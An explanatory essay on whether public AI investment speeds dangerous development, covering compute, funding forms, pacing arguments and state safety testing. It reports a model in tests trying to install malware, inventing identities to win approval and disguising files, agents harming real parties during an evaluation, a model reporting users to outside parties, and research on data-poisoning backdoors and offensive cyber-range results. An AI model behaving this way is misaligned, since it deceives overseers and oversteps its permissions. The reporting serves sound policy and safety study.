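# Does government investment in AI speed up dangerous development, and should it come with limits on harmful use?

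## What governments fund in AI, and what counts as a limit on harmful use

Government investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money, equipment and administrative help that states give to people who build or use AI systems. It ranges from university grants to part-ownership of companies. Researchers, officials and AI companies disagree about whether this investment makes AI more dangerous and whether it should come with limits on how anyone may use the results. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "AI investment" means, since the term can refer to a stake in a chipmaker, a chatbot for civil servants, or a laboratory that checks whether a new model would help someone attack a power grid.

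### Frontier AI and compute

The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Public money also pays for many specialized models, such as those that read cancer slides, which may perform very well without being frontier AI.

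Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. In practice, as Nagar and Eaves (2025) explain in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, the word usually refers to specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), in large data centres. Developers train a model by running it through an enormous body of text or other data and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that data well. Every answer the finished model produces then uses a little more compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but that models produce so many answers that these already took up most AI compute in early 2024. A government that buys chips may therefore be paying for new models, or only for more people to use existing ones.

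According to the same paper, one reason governments keep focusing on compute is that chips are physical objects a state can count, ship or withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. The supply chain for the best chips is also very narrow. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

### Five forms of support

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compares the programmes of nine governments and divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, data centres, models (with the data behind them), and applications. Public support reaches every layer and takes roughly five forms.

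Research grants pay for scientists and their students. Canada, for instance, supports a network of AI institutes that do research, train specialists and advise firms that want to adopt the technology.

Public compute is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allocates to researchers or firms. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Access terms differ a good deal between countries. British researchers and start-ups can use the Cambridge supercomputer, which received £36 million for expansion, for free (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The European Union's shared supercomputers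 are open to companies that commit to publishing their results. In China, researchers pay for compute much as they would for a utility, according to Nagar and Eaves.

A government can subsidise a company's costs or buy a stake in the company. Cohere, a Toronto firm that builds language models for businesses and governments, has had both kinds of support. The Government of Canada (2025) put up to C$240 million towards Cohere's C$725 million computing project. On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced up to C$1.6 billion for a shareholding, to be paid through a state-owned corporation in stages as Cohere meets milestones, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. In remarks carried by Boursorama's *IA* (2026), Carney said he was worried that a few companies in a few countries hold the most powerful models. In return for the investment,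 Cohere promised at least 1,000 technical jobs, C$1.7 billion of spending on computing infrastructure by 2030 and a Canadian headquarters. It also agreed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which is the only safety commitment listed in Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

A state can also hold shares in a company without having funded it. The US government invested $8.9 billion when it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. By contrast, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). On the reported terms, the public would gain a claim on OpenAI's profits, but the company would get no new money for chips.

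Procurement means buying AI systems, or access to them, for the government's own use. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would join Gemini on the portal its staff use for generative AI (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The amount spent depends on the contract's terms. Under the agreement described in Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026), federal, state and local agencies get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices without committing to a minimum, so total public spending isn't known in advance.

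Governments can help AI companies without giving them cash, through land, permits, electricity and visas. The UK designates "AI Growth Zones", where it tries to speed up planning decisions and grid connections for data centres. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* reports that North Lincolnshire Council has approved a one-gigawatt data centre in one such zone, with electricity generation nearby. This help doesn't appear in a budget as AI spending, but it could be worth more than a grant to a company waiting for a grid connection.

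Governments often combine these forms of support. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI unit buys shares in start-ups and offers each one up to a million GPU hours on public supercomputers. It also promises visa decisions within a working day to the companies it invests in, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls such arrangements the start of nationalisation. That seems exaggerated for a start-up with some free GPU hours, but less so for a company that has one government as its main customer, shareholder and chip supplier.

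### Capability funding, safety capacity and limits

Sorting support by its form leaves open what it is for, and here "AI investment" runs three things together.

Capability funding is public money or help that makes AI systems more powerful or more widely used. Most of the examples so far are capability funding, including the purchases, since a discount on Claude for state agencies spreads the technology even if it doesn't improve it.

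Safety capacity is the staff, tools and access a government has for testing AI systems and responding to their risks. The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models before their release. It removes many of the restrictions in the public versions and gives the models hard tasks to find out what harm they might do if misused.

A limit is a rule that somebody can enforce, so testing is not a limit. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains that UK AISI does not approve or ban models; it passes its findings to the developers, who decide what to do about them. Its access to models also depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month the UK's AI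 minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A government request does not count as a limit, because the company can in principle refuse it. In June 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small number of approved partners. The export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's most advanced models, and lifted at the end of June, did count as a limit because they had the force of law.

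Limits also depend on safety capacity. Sastry and colleagues observe that a law requiring safety measures during training does nothing unless the authorities can find out that a company has broken it. A state with limits but no safety capacity relies mostly on companies to report their own violations.

Spending is hard to classify because one purchase can support both AI development and research on its risks, as Isambard-AI has. The company Prima Mente used the machine to train Pleiades 2, a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that is meant to distinguish subtypes of Alzheimer's disease. University College London's UK-LLM project has spent more than half a million GPU hours there on language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. UK AISI, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used the same chips to study how an attacker might plant a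 hidden vulnerability in a model by slipping malicious documents into its training data. The researchers had expected the attack to require proportionally more documents for larger models, but found that about 250 were enough across a wide range of sizes.

Training a model can also be safety research, as another project on the supercomputer shows. Geodesic Research, working with UK AISI, trained language models from scratch to test whether stories about deceptive AI make a model more deceptive. The stories did have that effect, while stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect even when they made up just 0.1% of the data. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes all four projects. Classifying the £225 million as capability or safety spending requires a record of who received computing time and what they used it for.

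Public money does not always fund safety capacity. The Austrian magazine *trend* reports in *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* that UK AISI is getting extra computing capacity for testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with support from Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips.

### Limits on harmful use and limits on development

Limits on harmful use are enforceable rules on what private users or the state itself may do with AI, such as a law against using a chatbot to write malicious software. Limits on development govern how companies train, test and secure a system before anyone uses it. For example, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

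Most industries rely largely on rules for products and their use, plus liability when things go wrong. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to need such rules too, but argue that they are not enough on their own to address the worst risks, for two reasons. First, running a single copy of a model takes relatively little compute, so copies are hard to find once a developer has published the model or a thief has stolen it. Second, the damage may not depend on how much a model is used. One person who gets a model to design a new pathogen can pass the design on to anybody, and a model might do harm inside the company that built it before any customer uses it.

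According to Eastern Eye, UK AISI researchers running recent tests saw Anthropic's Mythos model try to install malicious software, invent identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrite files to look harmless, all without specific instructions to do so. Rules on use hardly cover this case, because a ban on using AI for cyberattacks restricts users who intend an attack, and these tests involved no such user.

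Limits on development also have problems, several of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and a small specialised system with a dangerous ability could fall below any compute threshold. Critics of licensing fear it would keep out new competitors and let the largest firms shape the rules in their own favour.

### Private misuse and state misuse

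Harmful use can also be divided by who does the harm. Private misuse includes criminals, extremists or ordinary people using AI to break into computer systems, get help with biological or chemical weapons, or make sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. The state is the obvious enforcer here, though it is unclear whether it has the laws and the means to catch offenders.

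Governments can also misuse AI themselves. The two most often discussed examples are mass surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In these cases, the government buys and uses the technology and also writes the law that would have to restrain that use.

In the United States, some of the most visible limits of this second kind have come from the sellers. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its own restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March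 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The discounted deal for civilian agencies still went ahead a month after the ruling. These contract terms bind only the parties who sign them, and a government that dislikes one company's terms can look for another supplier.

### Four views

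The first view is that public investment speeds up an already risky race, because it adds money and chips to a contest in which every developer fears falling behind. Sitaraman and Parek cite the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, on the downsides of such competition between nations.

The UK government holds that a state needs its own AI machines, expertise and companies to understand the risks and have any say over them. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

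Others think a lead over rival states is itself a form of protection, because the country with the strongest AI systems would have the military advantage and the most influence over how everyone else uses them. The Trump administration has made American leadership in AI a priority, and technology leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, tie AI innovation to national power.

The remaining view, pairing, is that governments should decide on capability funding and limits together, so that neither goes ahead alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a similar approach with the Pentagon, each offering its models with restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

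## The case that public investment speeds up dangerous AI

The view that public investment speeds up a risky race rests on two claims, that government money brings more powerful AI sooner and that getting it sooner is worse. Critics of the technology companies have described most of the ways state backing could speed up AI. Writers on catastrophic risk (harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse, up to human extinction) have argued that speed itself would be dangerous.

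### Why sooner could be worse

Faster AI development increases risk only if safety work needs calendar time. A company can double the compute for its next model by spending more money, but researchers still have to work out how to make powerful systems reliably do what their developers intend, legislatures have to pass laws, and new agencies have to hire people who understand the technology. If a subsidy brings a dangerous capability forward from 2032 to 2030, everyone working to protect against it has two fewer years.

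*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a paper on how quickly a regulator should let a risky technology grow, builds a model on the premise that harms are harder to mitigate once a technology is widespread. In the model, the technology is in either a bad or a good state, and mitigation, such as safety research or new laws, can move it from bad to good. The rate at which this happens depends on time and on the technology's scale, and it never rises with scale. Waiting therefore lets the regulator learn more about how dangerous the technology is and gives mitigation longer to work while the technology is still small. The model makes the premise precise but gives no evidence for it, because the authors assume the relationship between scale and mitigation rather than measure it. They do observe that the wish to "buy time" is widespread among frontier AI companies.

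Some people who accept the premise want a long delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a grim forecast of AI development in 2025, now proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Slower AI development helps only if safety research makes progress in the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models several rules for slowing AI down and varies how productive safety research is. With that productivity set at a quarter of the fitted value, a ceiling on risk made catastrophe 20.1 percentage points more likely. When safety research is weak, staying under the ceiling requires a much slower pace, and a small danger that lasts for years can add up to more than a large one that passes quickly. For example, a hypothetical 2% monthly chance of disaster adds up to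 about 22% over one year, while a 1% monthly chance adds up to about 30% over three. Whether a rule helps or hurts in the model depends on the assumptions about safety research, so this isn't a general finding against slowing down. It does imply that if public spending speeds up AI by a year, it does the most damage when safety research is going well, because researchers would have made the most progress in that year.

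The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) challenges the preference for delay, comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) and then pause briefly before full deployment. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's plan still requires developers who can stop at the right moment, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A race between states would make the pause harder to arrange.

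### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that governments probably can't stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but they can affect how fast different technologies develop and in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, drugs and sensors faster while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

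Sandberg gives a historical example in *Differential Technology Development*. He sees no strong reason why people had to begin long sea voyages before inventing vaccines, and the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice for funders, including governments setting research priorities. It suggests that it may be worth delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk while bringing forward safety, defensive and substitute technologies. As Sandberg explains the terms, a safety technology changes the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A defensive technology reduces the damage without changing the risky technology, as seat belts do in a car. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. The advice works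 only if somebody can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and can change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and an earlier abstract of the paper adds that the approach may still help when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

These arguments don't oppose progress itself. Google and the US National Security Agency, among others, are working on encryption that a quantum computer couldn't break. If they finish before anyone builds one that can break today's encryption, public money for quantum computing will have done no harm in this respect.

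Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if very powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. A grant for better testing methods could therefore reduce that risk, while spending the same money on larger general-purpose models could increase it. A grant that brought capability and safety research forward by the same amount would not change which arrived first, but it would give legislators less time to prepare.

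The principle can also support the opposite policy. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. He also saw an advantage in progress that helped attack and defence equally, if it happened in "countries we identify as responsible". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is more favourable to delay. It separates one-off dangers, which come from inventing a particular technology, from dangers that build up year by year, such as asteroid strikes. Since AI is probably the largest one-off danger, an extra year's delay might lower the total risk. A delay of centuries probably wouldn't, because other dangerous inventions would arrive in the meantime.

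### Support that works only at scale

Public investment could speed up the arrival of powerful AI in five ways: by making compute and talent cheaper, guaranteeing demand, producing research that other developers can use, prompting rival national programmes, and making governments more reluctant to regulate. The first two make little difference unless governments spend large sums.

Subsidies lower the price of what AI developers compete for, mainly chips, data centres and skilled people. The US CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, subsidises domestic chip factories. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion programme for "gigafactories", which would house 100,000 GPUs for training very large models, according to the AI Now Institute (2025). Officials hope that such spending will lead companies to invest more of their own money, an effect known as crowding in. Jake Sullivan, President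 Biden's national security adviser, described the administration's industrial strategy in those terms in a speech quoted in the AI Now Institute's *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?* (2024). If he was right, each public dollar spent on AI raises total investment by more than a dollar, which speeds up development further.

Bulk buying can also make a technology cheaper for everyone else. Sandberg points to solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. AI chips may follow a similar curve, but private companies already order so many that a government order hardly speeds up the next doubling. When the factories are sold out, a public order may simply take chips from another buyer. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's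 budget.

Government contracts give AI companies a dependable customer. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology firms between 2018 and 2022, according to Bego (2026) in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. That figure covers more than AI. AI Now puts all federal spending on AI-related contracts in 2022 at about $3.3 billion.

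A company can borrow against such contracts, and more cheaply if lenders expect the government to save it from bankruptcy. It may then build more data centres than its likely revenue justifies. AI Now argues that the race with China is helping to make American AI companies "too strategically important" to fail. Bego cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that the major AI companies would have to make up a shortfall of around $800 billion by 2028 to recoup their investments. She thinks governments might take over some infrastructure spending if the market stops paying for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has denied that the company is trying to become too big to fail. Bego acknowledges that military sales are too small to cover the shortfall, and the prospect of a rescue would sway lenders only if they believed the government would provide hundreds of billions of dollars.

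### Spillovers from public research

Publicly funded ideas can reach frontier developers at little cost through published papers and people who change jobs. Bego notes that Silicon Valley grew out of defence contracting, and that Cold War military contracts helped produce semiconductors, GPS and the internet. She thinks new defence spending could do something similar by concentrating AI specialists in a few places, where ideas and staff move between firms.

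Funders can't easily predict which results will matter. In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it in their stealth bomber project, as Sandberg recounts.

A grant's size is a poor guide to its effect, because an inexpensive idea can be worth more than a supercomputer, and frontier companies have the most compute to exploit it. Even safety funding can help commercial development, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. But Bego's historical examples come from a period when the state led the research. She writes that private companies now drive frontier innovation while militaries struggle to make full use of it, so much of the knowledge may flow from companies to governments.

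### Rival programmes and reluctant regulators

Even a small national programme can prompt other governments to respond, because they react to what they think it reveals about the country's intentions. An announcement alone may be enough. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan led by private companies, as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. The following month President Macron announced around €110 billion of investment pledges for French AI. Stargate didn't necessarily prompt the French pledges, and Bego described it as apparently dormant by April 2026, but a rival government has to decide how to respond before it knows how much of a plan will be built. Suppliers also have reasons to encourage governments to invest. Nvidia, which coined the term "sovereign AI" according to AI Now, sells the chips these programmes need.

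Bego describes how defence money could keep such a cycle going. In her scenario, high military spending draws commercial AI companies into defence work. Foreign customers start to see those companies' products as tools of the home government, and other states pay for their own chips, cloud services and models. Washington and Beijing then defend the market position of their own companies, which deepens the distrust.

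Parts of this have precedents. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and shares in Eutelsat, a European competitor, rose sharply. China has put state money into building its own advanced chip-printing machines since US-led restrictions cut it off from ASML's best ones.

The scenario still isn't evidence that public investment speeds up AI. Bego calls her conclusions speculative and leaves out AGI. Her scenario may not involve faster progress at the frontier, because she expects more countries to accept trusted products that are merely good enough. She also thinks a fall in AI valuations could shift attention to cheaper, open models.

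Public investment brings in more developers, which raises the risk of what Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. When any one actor can cause global harm by mistake, adding actors makes such a mistake more likely. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 14% with three developers and 54% with fifteen. Economists have used formal race models to study the separate question of whether a closer race also makes each developer less careful.

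A government that has invested in AI has something to lose by regulating it. Once Canada has bought its stake in Cohere, for instance, it would lose money on any rule that reduced the company's value. Even if the stake is small, a minister who has praised a national champion has a political interest in its success. Bego writes that governments may face pressure to relax rules for companies they consider vital. She adds that governments and companies that depend on each other could both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems.

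It is hard to show that the investment causes the reluctance to regulate. According to AI Now, industry-motivated opponents of regulation used the arms race argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. AI Now dates the turn to direct investment and subsidies to roughly the two years before its 2025 report, so opponents were already using the argument before that turn. Fear of falling behind may lead governments both to invest in AI and to avoid regulating it.

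### Corporate power and catastrophe

AI Now objects to the "arms race" mainly because of who gains from it. It argues that talk of a race with China brings AI companies money from their own government and from other states that want to compete, and lets them present demands for accountability as a threat to the national interest. AI Now concedes that the race also hurts some of these companies, since export restrictions close off foreign markets to Nvidia and Oracle. These arguments explain why companies promote the idea of a race, but they don't show whether the race is real, because companies could profit from the idea even if it were true.

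AI Now also objects that US policy treats advances in AI as progress without specifying a goal. Spending on green technology, by contrast, has the clear purpose of limiting climate change.

On this view, even public compute for universities can strengthen the largest companies. The US National AI Research Resource is a shared pool of computing power and data that the government presented as a way to "democratize" AI research. Two research institutes, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), objected while officials were still planning it. They argued that for years to come, the only plausible way to build the resource would be to license infrastructure from the same large companies whose power it was supposed to offset.

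They also argued that the planners had to address the discrimination and environmental damage that large AI systems cause, and that the planners had defined AI research too narrowly. They said that sharing government data raised privacy problems serious enough to justify a pause, and that the project encouraged a "tech cold war" story that benefited technology and defence companies and lacked robust evidence.

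These worries concern corporate power and present harms, and a person could hold all of them while regarding human extinction from AI as science fiction. They also support different remedies than worries about catastrophe do. AI Now and Data & Society want policies that reduce the power of the companies dominating AI and give the public more say over whether anyone builds and uses it. A publicly owned supercomputer that didn't depend on Amazon or Microsoft would answer their objection about corporate control, but to someone worried about catastrophe it could be one more place to train a dangerous model. A licensing system that left only three closely watched developers might make a catastrophic release less likely while making those three companies more powerful.

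Both groups could agree to withhold public money from frontier developers, but they would probably disagree about where to spend it instead. AI Now and Data & Society wanted the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, to invest in ways of bringing AI under democratic control. Someone following Sandberg's version of differential technology development would spend the money on making powerful AI safe before it arrives.

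## The case that governments need AI capacity to make AI safer

A government that wants to spend money on safety needs some AI capacity of its own. To find out whether a new model can break into a hospital's computers, officials need access to the model, people who understand such attacks, and machines to run the test on. Most of the expertise and compute belongs to a few companies. Supporters of public investment argue that a state that can't test a model can't set a sensible limit on it, check whether the developer is keeping to the limit, or enforce it. They conclude that governments have to pay for AI capacity before limits can work.

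### A public problem in private hands

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, describes AI risks as "a public problem in private hands". The government is responsible for national security, but AI companies know how the models work, and private firms own almost 94% of the compute in the United States. The government was better placed with nuclear technology because its laboratories, such as Los Alamos, led the development.

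Companies lack some of the necessary knowledge too. They may not be able to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the relevant information is classified. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to assess that risk in its models.

Governments mostly rely on companies to volunteer what they know, and Egan and colleagues expect companies to volunteer less as disclosure becomes more damaging to them. Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but then launched Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing even a brief safety document. Anthropic was criticised when it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models, but Anthropic's had looked worse because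 the company disclosed it. Lawyers reportedly advised another frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

Egan and colleagues want the US government to build three capacities. The first, which they call situational awareness, is the ability to detect what new models can do and work out why it matters. Much of its value is that it gives governments time to prepare. Cheaper and freely downloadable models usually match a frontier model's abilities soon afterwards, so testing the best model today gives some idea of what criminals will be able to use later. In the meantime, a government can strengthen power grids or expand its defences against disease, neither of which requires regulating AI.

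Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly. A US federal regulation typically takes two to three years. The length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and the plan's delivery in July 2025. Egan and colleagues propose preparing for particular scenarios, with a list of the legal powers available in each. They also want a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary arrangements fail. One possible legal basis for compulsion is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden based his reporting rule for large training runs on it, and critics objected that he had stretched a wartime law to regulate private companies in peacetime.

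The last capacity, incident response, means containing the damage when something goes wrong and learning from it. It requires agencies and companies to practise together and agree on what counts as an AI incident. Such incidents have become less hypothetical since the paper appeared. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the British Budget that month included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

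Supporting government AI capacity doesn't require supporting strict limits on AI. Egan and colleagues want to avoid heavy regulation, and they think a government that understands the risks is less likely to overreact. They cite nuclear power as a warning. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, but after it and Chernobyl the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. People who want few rules on AI and people who want many can therefore both support a government testing laboratory, though that shared support might not last if the laboratory reports something alarming.

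The claim that limits depend on state testing is also too broad. Police can enforce a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children by examining the images, without knowing much about the model that made them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and neither duty requires the state to test anything. Testing is essential when a rule depends on what a model can do. For example, a ban on releasing models that can take over a company's network unaided can be enforced only if someone is able to test whether a model can do that.

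The evaluator doesn't have to be a government. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has recommended METR, a Californian research organisation. But a Bloomberg columnist in Mint in September 2026 says there are questions about METR's independence, and argues that a government assessor would provide a clearer route from testing to enforcement.

### What a state evaluator does

UK AISI is the most developed example. It has more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives AISI's purpose as "building scientific capability inside government" to understand AI systems as they develop.

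Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts saying that UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had helped them find holes in their defences against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The companies have an interest in appearing cooperative, but fixing such holes directly improves safety, and it didn't require any new law.

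UK AISI's tests of hacking ability are an example of such work. The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

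Each of these challenges tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack chains many steps together. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10.

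These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI wrote that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and began building a harder test.

The result was Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It simulates a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The designers had planted a route for the attacker to find in earlier ranges, but they didn't deliberately leave one in this range, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to try to gain control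 of the research systems.

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test hypotheses about the network, behavior UK AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

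The test was still easier than its designers intended. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, an important Windows protection was off, and no human security team was watching. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But UK AISI thinks the models could do better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance.

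I would trust the comparison between models more than the absolute result, since all three attacked the same range.

A state with its own testers can also act on such findings. The NCSC advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The Prime Minister saw the findings before saying publicly that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

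### Testing without the power to stop a release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before those findings appeared. The company said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. If the institute had thought those safeguards inadequate, it could only have told OpenAI and ministers, because it can't block a release or require a company to hand over a model. The columnist in Mint questions the point of monitoring a dangerous technology that you can't stop anyone from building.

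A warning is still useful when people can protect themselves. A company that learns in December that hacking has become cheaper can fix its network in January. A warning helps much less with a model that can design a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than copying the model's files.

Giving UK AISI legal powers could also make some companies less cooperative. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Egan and colleagues similarly argue that CAISI's success depends on good relations with developers while information sharing remains voluntary. A company that willingly gives an institute access to a model might hesitate if the institute could ban that model. A legal right of access would solve this for companies Britain can compel, but most frontier developers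 are American, and Britain's main leverage over them is its power to stop them selling to British customers.

Testing itself carries risks. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

### Public compute for safety research

Evaluators mostly find out what a finished model does. Research is needed to explain why it does that and how to make the next one behave better, and much of this work requires large models. In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional pointed out that Stanford, a leading university for AI, had only several hundred of Nvidia's best chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. It argued that universities had bright people who could work on alignment (making models act on human values) and interpretability (understanding how they work), but lacked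 the computing power. Its author, a strong critic of California's proposed AI safety law of that year, wanted the government to build research infrastructure instead of telling developers what to do.

Academics can do some of this work on small models, but they can't always tell whether the results apply to large ones. In the data-poisoning study on Isambard-AI, for example, the researchers had to train models of several sizes to find out whether larger ones were harder to attack.

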